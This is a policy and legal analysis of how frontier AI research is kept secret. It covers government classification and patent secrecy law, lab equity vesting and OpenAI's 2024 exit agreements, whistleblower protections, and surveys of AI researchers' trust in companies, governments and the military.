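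According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office, about their progress on the mathematics behind encryption. An agency can classify its own analysis of what a lab tells it, and it controls the copy it receives. This probably does not give the agency control of the lab's original, since the lab can still decide who sees that.

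The sharing could still bring some of the lab's work under classification rules. If the agency sends back a classified analysis, only cleared employees may read it, and any lab document that draws on it must carry its classification marking. After a year of such exchanges, the lab might struggle to show which ideas it had before the agency helped.

VandeHei reports that the administration asked the labs to pause their work on breaking encryption, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. The administration may have asked because it lacked the power to order a pause, though governments often ask first even when they have that power.

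Such sharing is likely to grow. In June 2026 President Trump issued an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He asked developers to voluntarily give the government certain new models up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to the law firm McDermott's summary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). The White House also told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, so a lab's researchers might be unable to see how the government rated their own model.

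Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the detailed framework was still not public in October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered. In the title, Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. If that system became formal, officials might argue that the 30-day procedure applied to the labs, because it covers an agency's licensees as well as its contractors. But a licence would not obviously make a lab's research the government's property.

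### Nuclear secrets in private hands

The Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data applies regardless of who owns the data or paid for the work. It covers all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that fuels them, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified. Mark and Scher note that the Act applies even to academics.

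An AI lab could therefore create Restricted Data by accident. Suppose its staff test whether a new model can help someone design a bomb, and the model works out a correct detail that the government has never released. The transcript would seem to be Restricted Data as soon as it existed, and the employees reading it would probably have no clearance. The Act's definition depends on what the data concern and makes no exception for data that a machine produces, although the Act was not written with such a case in mind.

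The Atomic Energy Act does not cover a better method of training models or an attack on a cipher, however dangerous either may be. Congress found that it could not keep the whole nuclear field closed. In 1954 it revised the 1946 Act to let industry use nuclear information for civilian power and to let officials declassify data if release would not create an undue risk. A similar law for AI would need a much wider commercial exception from the start, because hundreds of millions of people already use AI products.

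### The Progressive case

In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no clearance, used published sources, visits to nuclear plants and interviews to work out roughly how a hydrogen bomb works. He wrote an article about it for The Progressive, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, to show that secrecy around the bomb mostly kept citizens from debating it. The government asked a federal court to stop publication, arguing that the article contained Restricted Data, although neither Morland nor the magazine had promised to keep anything secret.

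Judge Robert Warren granted the order. He accepted that the article was not a set of instructions for building a bomb at home, but thought it might help a country that was already trying to build one. Wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war. He thought that was so much worse than wrongly restricting the magazine's freedom to publish that he was willing to risk the restriction.

The magazine appealed. That September, before the appeals court ruled, a Wisconsin newspaper, the Press Connection, published a letter containing much of the same information. The government then dropped its case, which ended the appeal without a decision and avoided a possible loss. The Progressive printed the article.

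The case therefore did not settle whether Congress may forbid people to publish their own discoveries. One district judge had ruled that it may, but in a preliminary order that binds no other court. According to Mark and Scher, the case remains the only one to test the Restricted Data rule directly against the First Amendment. They add that the rule stands because the Supreme Court has never ruled on it.

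A prior restraint may protect an objective secret only briefly. The magazine obeyed Warren's order for about six months, but the information came out anyway because other people could assemble it too.

### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers a wider range of subjects than the Atomic Energy Act, but only when somebody applies for a patent. If the head of an interested agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent (Federal Register, 2025). An order lasts a year. The government can renew it indefinitely, and an inventor who discloses the invention anyway faces a $10,000 fine and two years in prison, according to *Your patent sucks* by the patent attorney Hansen (2026).

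The government can impose secrecy orders even on inventions it neither owns nor controls, which the Federation of American Scientists' *invention secrecy 2011* (2011) called remarkable. Officials call an order on a private inventor a "John Doe" order. The Federation's earlier note, *invention secrecy up slightly* (2007), described these orders as a constitutional anomaly because they seem to restrict private speech, but nobody had successfully challenged them in court by then.

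Patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of September 2024, the latest official count available. Hansen gave a total of 6,543 in February 2026, which is plausible, but he cited no source.

Agencies imposed 356 new orders in the 2024 fiscal year, almost three times as many as the year before. The Navy and Air Force asked for most of them, and the NSA for only two. None of the 356 were John Doe orders, compared with 25 the previous year, so the increase does not show that the government was restricting more private research. In more than 25 years of practice, Hansen has never had a client receive an order. He thinks they mostly affect inventions that companies develop with the government.

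The NSA has used the Act against independent cryptographers, though. In 1978 it obtained a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. He and his university protested, and the agency backed down within months. His case is limited evidence that researchers resist state secrecy when it is applied to work they regard as their own.

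Inventors who object can petition the patent office and then appeal, but Hansen says they cannot ask a court to lift the order. They can claim compensation from the government, but they have to prove what they lost, which is difficult if the order kept the invention off the market, because they will have no sales as evidence.

A frontier lab can avoid all this by not applying for a patent. Labs usually prefer to keep training methods as trade secrets anyway. The Act also doesn't stop a researcher from publishing a paper about an invention that nobody has tried to patent. It therefore gives the government little power over the algorithmic insights that Aschenbrenner most wanted to protect.

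### A law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act

Congress could fill the gap with a new statute, and Mark and Scher examine a possible version. It would authorise certain agencies to classify particular kinds of AI research, including research done outside government. Researchers could publish classified findings only after officials declassified them, and those who published without permission would face penalties like those for disclosing other classified information. Mark and Scher pair this with a licensing system for releasing models, and think the Atomic Energy Act is the best precedent for the rules on research. They call both policies sound but do not argue for prioritising them over other measures.

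Mark and Scher compare computer chips to nuclear fuel and algorithmic advances to nuclear physics. The analogy is useful but limited, because nuclear law can define its subject by a few materials and one type of weapon, whereas the same AI training method may improve a chatbot, a medical tool and a cyberattack. They also concede that secrecy would be harder to enforce for AI, since someone who learns an AI method may be able to try it on ordinary computers, while using a nuclear secret required scarce material.

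The main legal objection comes from the First Amendment, under which courts presume that a prior restraint is unconstitutional. Mark and Scher say that to get one, the government has to show that publication "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. The phrase comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government failed to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. It appeared in a concurring opinion that only two justices signed, so the test is somewhat less settled than Mark and Scher suggest, but the presumption against prior restraints is very strong.

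The First Amendment would protect some of a lab's work more strongly than the rest. Mark and Scher compare AI research with the encryption program that Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish in the 1990s without a government licence. Courts sided with him because programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, though the decision does not bind other courts today. On this reasoning, training algorithms are probably protected speech, but model weights probably are not, because they are long lists of numbers that people don't use to communicate with one another. Academic research would have strong protection, and company research perhaps somewhat less.

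If they are right, the government could most easily restrict weights, which labs can already guard with computer security. It would have the most trouble restricting insights, which trade secret law also protects least well.

In September 2025, Mark and Scher thought that a court would want hard evidence of danger, and that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. The cryptography discoveries of 2026 give the government a more concrete case. VandeHei reports that the labs thought they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, and a judge can understand what would follow if criminals could read bank traffic. But Anthropic and OpenAI stated that their discoveries posed no immediate threat, which would make it harder for the government to prove immediate damage. I would be surprised if this evidence led a court to uphold a ban on publishing general training methods,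 but a short ban on publishing a working attack might survive.

The First Amendment restrains the government but not private employers. Google DeepMind can forbid a researcher to publish a training method and fire her if she does, while Congress might be unable to ban the same paper. The government can avoid much of this restriction if she agrees to secrecy, since the Supreme Court enforced Frank Snepp's secrecy agreement with the CIA even though his book revealed no secrets. Officials who want to control private research therefore have a legal reason to ask researchers to sign such agreements, usually as part of getting a security clearance.

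### What a clearance would demand of a lab's staff

A lab's researchers can be cleared only if an agency sponsors them because they need particular classified information. The company normally needs a clearance too, and officials examine its foreign owners and investors before granting one. The NSA's proposed clearance rule for cryptography would need some further legal basis to cover labs without such an arrangement.

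Each researcher would then fill in a long questionnaire about her past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign travel, debts, criminal record and drug use. Investigators check her answers against records and may interview her, her colleagues and her neighbours. Officials weigh what they find, so a single problem need not disqualify her. Cannabis use can still count against her, because it remains illegal under federal law though California allows it. Some intelligence work also requires a polygraph test.

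The scrutiny continues after a researcher gets her clearance. The government runs automated checks on her records, and she has to report close and continuing relationships with foreigners and, in advance, any foreign trips. Ordinary dealings with a colleague from abroad usually don't count, but a close friendship may. At a lab with staff from many countries, she could have to report friendships with people she sees every day.

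Standard Form 312 does not require a cleared cryptographer to submit her writing for review, but other rules often would. A contractor generally needs approval before releasing information about a classified contract, even if the information is unclassified. People with access to sensitive intelligence sign a further agreement to submit anything they write that might draw on it, and cryptographers at the NSA often fall into this group. If she wanted to publish on a related subject, she might have to wait for officials to decide whether her idea came from her own work or the agency's.

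Most foreign nationals, including permanent residents, would be excluded. The government occasionally gives a non-citizen limited access because of a rare skill, but not to Top Secret information, and generally not to intelligence or to the systems that protect government communications. This exception would therefore be little help to a foreign cryptographer, or to most of the Chinese researchers whom Harris and Harris described.

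A security clearance would help in one way to get researchers to accept secrecy, because those who could read the government's evidence could better judge whether a secret deserved keeping.

### Penalties and defences

A person who steals a trade secret for a competitor faces the same maximum prison term as one who gives defence information to a journalist. The two offences differ more in the legal defences available to the accused.

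| Type of secret | Maximum prison term | Main defences and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | 10 years, or 15 if the thief means to benefit a foreign government | Independent discovery; reverse engineering; the information was generally known or poorly guarded; confidential report of a suspected crime to an official or lawyer |
| Classified defence information | 10 years for most unauthorised disclosures; life, or in some cases death, for passing it to a foreign government | The government did not guard the information closely; the person did not act wilfully; disclosure went through an authorised channel |
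| Restricted Data | 10 years with reason to believe disclosure would harm the US or help another country; life if that was the intention | The information was declassified or outside the definition; independent discovery is no defence |
| Invention under a secrecy order | 2 years | The person did not know of the order; the government had lifted it or given permission |

The main statute on defence information, part of the Espionage Act of 1917, covers information relating to the national defence and does not use the word "classified". Courts have generally limited it to information the government itself closely guards, so a lab's own results would probably fall outside it unless the government had acquired some control over them. A separate provision covers classified information about government codes and ciphers. It could matter to lab cryptographers because American agencies protect their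 messages with AES, a standard cipher that private companies also use.

Prosecutors don't bring every case they could. A trial may force them to confirm or reveal more secrets, so agencies often deal with leaks through internal discipline, as Mark and Scher note. A cleared researcher who leaks is more likely to lose her clearance than to be prosecuted.

The rules for reporting wrongdoing also differ. A lab employee may take a trade secret to her lawyer, but a clearance holder generally may not show a lawyer a classified document unless the government has authorised that lawyer to see it. The clearance holder can go to an inspector general or, under certain procedures, to the intelligence committees in Congress. If she goes to a newspaper, she cannot count on a public-interest defence in court.

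## Equity, mission and exit terms in researchers' contracts

The government enforces secrecy mostly through penalties. A frontier lab can threaten to sue, but it also offers researchers who sign a high salary, shares in the company and, at some labs, a part in a mission to make AI safe. These inducements may explain much of researchers' willingness to sign.

### How researchers earn their shares

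A lab usually promises a new researcher shares and hands them over gradually, a process called vesting. According to Walker's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, the standard start-up schedule lasts four years and has a one-year "cliff". An employee who leaves in her first year gets nothing. On her first anniversary she gets a quarter of the shares at once, and the rest usually follow in monthly or quarterly instalments.

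OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee, which *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) calls the highest of any tech start-up in history. Anthropic's wage bill exceeds $100,000 per employee per month, according to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026). When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of equity (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*), an average of about $44 million each, though early employees presumably hold far more than recent recruits.

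Suppose a researcher joins a lab that promises her $6 million in shares over four years, which matches OpenAI's average if that average is per year. The shares vest monthly, and their price stays the same.

| When she leaves | What she keeps with a one-year cliff | What she keeps without a cliff |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 months | Nothing | $1.25 million |
| After 12 months | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
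| After 18 months | $2.25 million | $2.25 million |
| After 4 years | $6 million | $6 million |

If she leaves after ten months, the cliff costs her $1.25 million for work she has already done. The other $4.75 million was pay for work she has not done yet, so losing it is less of a penalty than it looks. But if the share price has doubled by the time she leaves after 18 months, the shares she gives up are worth $7.5 million, and an ordinary new job won't make up for that. She normally loses the same amount if the lab dismisses her. A new researcher who wants to challenge her managers about a safety finding therefore risks losing the most to the cliff just before her first anniversary.

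Competition for researchers has pushed OpenAI to give up its vesting cliff, which made it expensive for new recruits to leave early. The company cut the cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025, and xAI reportedly made a similar change that summer, according to Fortune (2025). In December OpenAI told staff that it was dropping the six-month wait too. Fidji Simo, its head of applications, said the change would encourage new employees to take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares vested, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports.

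Anthropic seems to have kept some waiting period before shares vest. Jacob Coxon, who worked on the first and largest stage of training its models, resigned in September 2026 because he thought the labs were racing recklessly towards AI that improves itself. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said, which is a fair reason to take him seriously. His resignation shows that unvested shares won't keep everyone at a lab, but not how many colleagues with similar doubts decided to wait.

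Researchers earn these shares by staying in their jobs, not by keeping secrets, and their promise of secrecy continues after the lab stops paying them. The shares do give them a financial stake in the secrets, but it is small, so shares do more to retain researchers than to prevent leaks. If a researcher holds $44 million of Anthropic stock and a leaked training method lowers the price by one percent, she loses $440,000. Few methods are likely to move the price of a trillion-dollar company that much, a rival's pay offer could easily exceed that loss, and she would lose nothing if she had already sold.

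### How a public listing changes the incentive to stay

Employees of a private company usually can't sell their vested shares until the company holds a tender offer, in which it lets chosen investors buy from staff at a set price. *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* (Goldman, 2024) reports that in late 2024 SoftBank offered about 400 current and former OpenAI employees $210 a share, and that each could sell up to $10 million worth. Because the company decides when to hold a tender and who may take part, a former employee with most of her wealth in its shares has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

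Anthropic's employees offered fewer shares in the company's 2026 tender than investors wanted to buy, according to TenderOffer.co's *Anthropic Completes Tender Offer, But Employees Hold Onto Shares* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Some may have kept their shares out of loyalty to the company, but anyone who expected the price to rise would also have had reason to keep them.

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November at an offering price of $83. Staff could sell 10 percent of their holdings that day, according to Dina's *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026). MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts the limit at 315 million shares for current and former staff, consultants and directors other than the founders, worth about $26 billion at the offering price. The holders agreed to a lock-up, which restricts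 sales of the rest and ends in stages between mid-December and the following year.

A lock-up delays a sale whether or not the seller still works at the company, so only unvested shares give her a reason to stay. The listing makes leaving easier for a researcher who joined early and has vested most of her shares, since she will soon be able to sell them without needing the company to arrange a tender. A newer colleague still has to stay to collect hers, though she can now look up what leaving would cost her on any given day. That cost fell quickly at first, as the shares opened at $111.50 and ended their second day at $88.30.

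Most of the staff may be closer to the second position. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that half of Anthropic's employees had been there for less than about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). If all employees were on a one-year cliff, more than half had no vested shares to sell at the listing. On the first day of trading, Palazzolo raised the question of whether employees would leave in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* It was too early to answer in early December, because the lock-up still covered most of the shares.

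The listing also gave Anthropic's researchers a further reason, under federal insider-trading law, to keep some of the company's secrets, although few of them would think of this as state secrecy. News of an unreleased model's capabilities might move the share price, and an employee who trades on it, or tips off a friend to do so, may be committing a crime. According to AskFuzz (2026), citing The Information, Anthropic considered making all rank-and-file employees sell shares through trading plans set in advance.

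### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had used shares its employees had already earned to keep them from criticising it after they left. Several prominent people resigned that May, including the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike. The two had led a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people, and OpenAI dissolved it, as Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly* recounts. Hardly any former employees would talk, so outsiders speculated about what had happened.

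The journalist Kelsey Piper reported for Vox that an OpenAI exit agreement barred people from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and that even admitting the agreement existed violated it (quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). OpenAI reportedly threatened to take away the vested equity of those who refused to sign, which could be worth millions of dollars, according to AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024).

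An OpenAI separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested shares. In two cases Vox reviewed, the long and complicated exit documents expired after only seven days. The founding documents of the company that held employees' equity also gave OpenAI broad power to cancel a former employee's shares or stop her from selling them, so she could keep quiet and still be unable to sell. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that April, refused to sign, though he expected to lose about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

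OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded the day after Piper's first report. "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop," he wrote, as quoted by Business Insider. He apologised for the provision and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. According to Gizmodo, he wrote that he "did not know this was happening and I should have".

A few days later Vox published documents that made this harder to believe. Altman had signed the equity company's founding documents, dated April 2023, and other senior executives had signed the exit papers. The blogger Hasnain quotes a passage from Vox in which Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had noticed it only about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault. Altman may have signed a long legal document without reading the provision. But Todor Markov, a former OpenAI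 researcher who by then worked for a competitor, Anthropic, declared in a 2025 court filing that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, as Fortune (2025) reports.

Within about a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo kept his shares. The company also released former employees from the promise not to criticise it, except where it had made the same promise to them.

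In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's employee agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up government whistleblower rewards. An SEC rule forbids impeding people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such reports and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The SEC does not appear to have announced any penalty.

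The episode is strong evidence that some employees' consent was neither informed nor free. A researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022 knew that shares were part of her pay, but she had little chance of knowing that a clause in another company's paperwork might let OpenAI take them back. The people best placed to warn her had left, and many of them had promised not to mention the agreement. By the time she resigned, she would have understood the terms, but OpenAI offered her nothing for signing except shares she already owned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that the threat was "egregious and unusual".

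Like DeepMind's petitioners, OpenAI's critics objected to a ban on criticism, and former employees still had to keep the company's technical secrets after it backed down. OpenAI reversed course quickly, which counts in favour of private employers. It had good reason to, because it needed to recruit from a small group of people who had just read about its contracts. An agency with a standard, non-negotiable form is under less pressure from recruits to change it.

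### Mission as part of the offer

Researchers at frontier labs also accept secrecy for the sake of a mission. OpenAI's 2018 Charter said the company's main duty was to humanity and promised that OpenAI would stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that came close to building AGI first. It also said that safety and security concerns would probably lead OpenAI to publish less of its research over time, while making it more important to share safety research. People who joined after 2018 therefore had some notice that secrecy would increase, and a reason for it unrelated to profit.

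The argument that secrecy serves safety is roughly that somebody will build very powerful AI, and it would be better if a careful company did so first. That company needs money and a lead over its competitors, and publishing its methods would help less careful companies catch up. On this view, a researcher who cares about safety should keep the methods secret even if she would rather publish. In Anthropic's version, which a spokesperson gave to Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, a company that succeeds commercially while building AI carefully can start "a race to the top on safety".

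This argument could persuade a researcher who does not care about the share price. But it works only if her lab is more careful than the labs that would catch up, and would use its lead to be careful.

Labs have tried to make the mission binding. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to go public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally elects most of the board. OpenAI also became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and a nonprofit foundation controls it.

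A duty to balance several interests leaves directors a lot of discretion. The people who would suffer from a badly built model can't enforce that duty, because Delaware lets only shareholders sue. At a listed company, shareholders need to hold two percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Many of Anthropic's longer-serving employees could probably meet that threshold on their own. But a court would be unlikely to overrule directors who had no personal stake in a decision and had informed themselves properly.

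Anthropic's employees also have a vote. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company has five classes of common stock and sold only one to the public. Another, Class E, was created for employees other than the founders. Its shares pay nothing and carry votes only on a limited set of matters. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

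This partly answers Anderson's complaint that workers have no say in how their employers govern them, though it gives them a say only in who controls the company, not in what researchers may publish. It could also work against the mission. If the trust wanted to slow the company down for safety, employees with tens of millions of dollars in company shares would have a strong financial reason to help the founders overrule the trust.

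### When staff say the mission has been abandoned

If researchers accept secrecy partly because of the company's mission, some should feel less bound to keep its secrets when they think it has dropped that mission. Several departures provide a rough test of this.

Several former OpenAI employees told Nolan that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, though some also mentioned personal conflicts. When Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused the company of betraying its nonprofit mission. They said OpenAI had used its nonprofit structure to recruit and had assured staff that nonprofit control was essential.

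Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* reports that before Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, where he was an economics researcher, he accused the company in an internal message of turning his team into a propaganda arm and discouraging research critical of AI's effects. If he was right, the safety argument for secrecy does not cover the findings OpenAI was holding back, because they could not have helped anyone build a dangerous model.

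Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (Fortune, 2026). He objected particularly to AI that improves itself. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as placing such AI at the core of its business plan. The company argues that it has to keep up with its competitors to have any influence, so the plan that led Coxon to leave could persuade a colleague to stay.

Some colleagues shared his fear but did not resign. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly confirmed while still employed there that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*. A resignation may also have little to do with the company's conduct. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic earlier in 2026, wrote that he hoped to study poetry.

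These people mostly used their freedom to warn the public or accuse their employers. Coxon had worked on training methods, but he posted a warning about where the research was heading. One would expect this given his views, since publishing a better training method would speed up the race he wanted to stop. A researcher who loses faith in her lab's mission has one less reason to hide its dangers, but she may have a stronger reason to hide its methods. Someone who mainly feared that a few companies would gain too much power might instead want the methods published.

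Famous resignations are a poor sample. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, and those who lost faith but stayed, or who left quietly, don't appear in the news.

### What a lab employee can lawfully report

A researcher who wants to warn people about a danger has lawful ways to do so, but they are narrower than she might expect. In June 2024, shortly after the OpenAI episode, thirteen people published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and the other two of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI.

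They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested shares.
2. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

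The third request is some of the best evidence about which company secrets researchers accept, because people angry enough to organise a public protest still thought their employers were entitled to keep trade secrets. The fourth request would sometimes excuse a breach of confidentiality. The signatories thought they needed this because ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, and much of what worried them about AI was legal.

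The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who take a trade secret to an official or a lawyer, but its main weakness is that they must be reporting a suspected violation of law. It doesn't help a researcher whose lab breaks no law by training a model she thinks is very dangerous, and it never covers giving the secret to a journalist. The immunity also applies under state trade secret law and to court filings under seal. An employer that fails to mention it in an employee's confidentiality agreement can't recover extra damages or legal fees from her.

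California filled part of this gap with SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026. It protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to suitable people inside the company, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel.

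But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who trains models, as Coxon did, might not qualify, even though she might well be the first to notice that a model had learned something dangerous. In that case she would do best to tell a colleague on the safety team. Other California laws protect her if she reports an actual violation of law.

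Going public also gave Anthropic's staff more legal protection as whistleblowers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars listed companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders. A researcher who reasonably believed that the prospectus had misled investors about a serious safety problem could now report it to a federal regulator or to Congress with that protection.

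The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in May 2025, would protect more people. It would cover reports of dangers to public safety as well as violations of law, and would stop employers from using contracts to waive the protection. It would also protect employees who report security failures that might let foreigners acquire AI technology. The internal memo that Aschenbrenner wrote about OpenAI's weak security before it fired him seems close to what the sponsors had in mind.

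In his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the bill's main sponsor, Chuck Grassley, argues that AI companies' confidentiality and severance agreements discourage staff from going to the government. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups backed the bill in a letter to the chairman of the Senate's health and labour committee. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, the bill has apparently not moved since it went to that committee on the day it was introduced. If it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

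### Reporting wrongdoing inside the classified system

People who work with intelligence secrets have had a formal channel for much longer. A 1998 law lets intelligence employees and contractors take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing in government agencies. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible. The agency head then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees in Congress. If the inspector general finds the complaint not credible, the employee can go to the committees directly, after telling the agency head and following instructions on how to protect the secrets.

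One advantage of this channel over a lab employee's options is that the inspector general's staff and the committees can read the classified evidence and have experience judging it. California's attorney general may be willing to listen to a researcher who describes a dangerous model, but his office would probably need outside help to decide whether she was right. The inspector general channel covers serious abuses as well as crimes, but not policy disagreements. An employee who only thinks her agency has kept a secret too long would have to challenge the classification instead.

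The agency still has some control over the process. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting head of the intelligence agencies did not forward it to Congress within seven days because the Justice Department advised him that the law did not require him to. Congress received the complaint in late September, after the dispute had become public.

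Retaliation is also harder for a cleared employee to fight. The law forbids agencies to revoke a clearance as punishment for lawful whistleblowing, but an employee who loses hers generally has to appeal within the executive branch, because judges don't normally review the merits of clearance decisions. Until she gets it back, she can't do her old job for any employer. A lab employee who loses her job for making a protected report can sue, and she can usually find work at another lab.

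If the government classified a lab's research, the lab's employees would lose some of the channels they now have for reporting dangers. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act applies only to trade secret law, so it would not protect a researcher who disclosed classified results. She also could not send them to California's attorney general under SB 53 unless the government had authorised that office to receive them. She would have to report the danger to an inspector general or to Congress, even if it came entirely from her employer.

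## What AI researchers say about employers, governments and the military

A contract shows what a researcher agreed to, but she may have signed it to get company shares. Surveys are more direct evidence of what AI researchers think of companies, governments and armed forces. Since 2018, thousands of employees have also signed letters about their employers' work for the Pentagon. The surveys and letters show plenty of distrust of the military but contain very little about classification, so they are an uncertain guide to how researchers would react to it.

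### Whom researchers trusted in 2019

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 researchers contacted in September and October 2019, 524 (17 percent) answered at least part of the survey. One question asked respondents to suppose that certain organisations could strongly shape advanced AI, and to rate how much they trusted each one to do so in the public's best interests, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal of trust). A 2018 survey had asked 2,000 American adults similar questions.

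| Organisation | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific organisations | 2.12 | 1.35 |
| European Union | 1.98 | no comparable question |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 | 1.44 (asked about non-profits, with OpenAI as the example) |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| Government of the country where the researcher works | 1.33 | no comparable question |
| US government | 0.94 | 1.05 |
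| US military (researchers in the US only) | 0.73 | 1.56 |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.78 |

Researchers in the United States trusted the military less than half as much as the public did. Only 56 researchers rated the military, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

The companies scored higher, though not very high. Google scored about the same as the governments of the countries where respondents worked. The US government scored lower, but people working all over the world rated it. Among researchers who took their first degree in the United States, the US government scored 1.08 and Google 1.41, though no more than 32 people rated either. American researchers therefore probably trusted a leading lab somewhat more than their government, and much more than its military. Respondents as a whole trusted scientific associations most, but these have no part in company secrecy or state classification.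 OpenAI's score dates from the year it set up a profit-making arm, and it might be lower now.

In the survey, 59 percent of researchers also agreed that institutions should review work that might do harm before publishing it. Zhang and colleagues described this review as a discussion of at least an hour that included the lead and senior authors and could end in a decision not to publish parts of the work. Most researchers thus accepted some withholding for safety, but through a process that gave the authors a say, whereas an official can classify a result without consulting them.

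Of the researchers surveyed, 84 percent thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22 percent said the same of the trained model. Most therefore accepted some secrecy about model weights, but thought they had a duty to publish at least an outline of the algorithmic insights that Aschenbrenner most wants to protect. Respondents in industry and academia did not differ significantly. Within a few years the frontier labs were withholding many of their methods and still had no trouble hiring, which suggests that researchers will set this norm aside for a good enough job.

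### What put AI professionals off Pentagon work

One survey mentioned classification, but only as an item in a list. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) reported the survey in *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Between March and May 2020, they emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American AI companies and got 160 responses. Of the 140 who said how they felt about working on an AI project funded by the Defense Department, 38 percent were positive, nearly 40 percent were neutral and under a quarter were negative.

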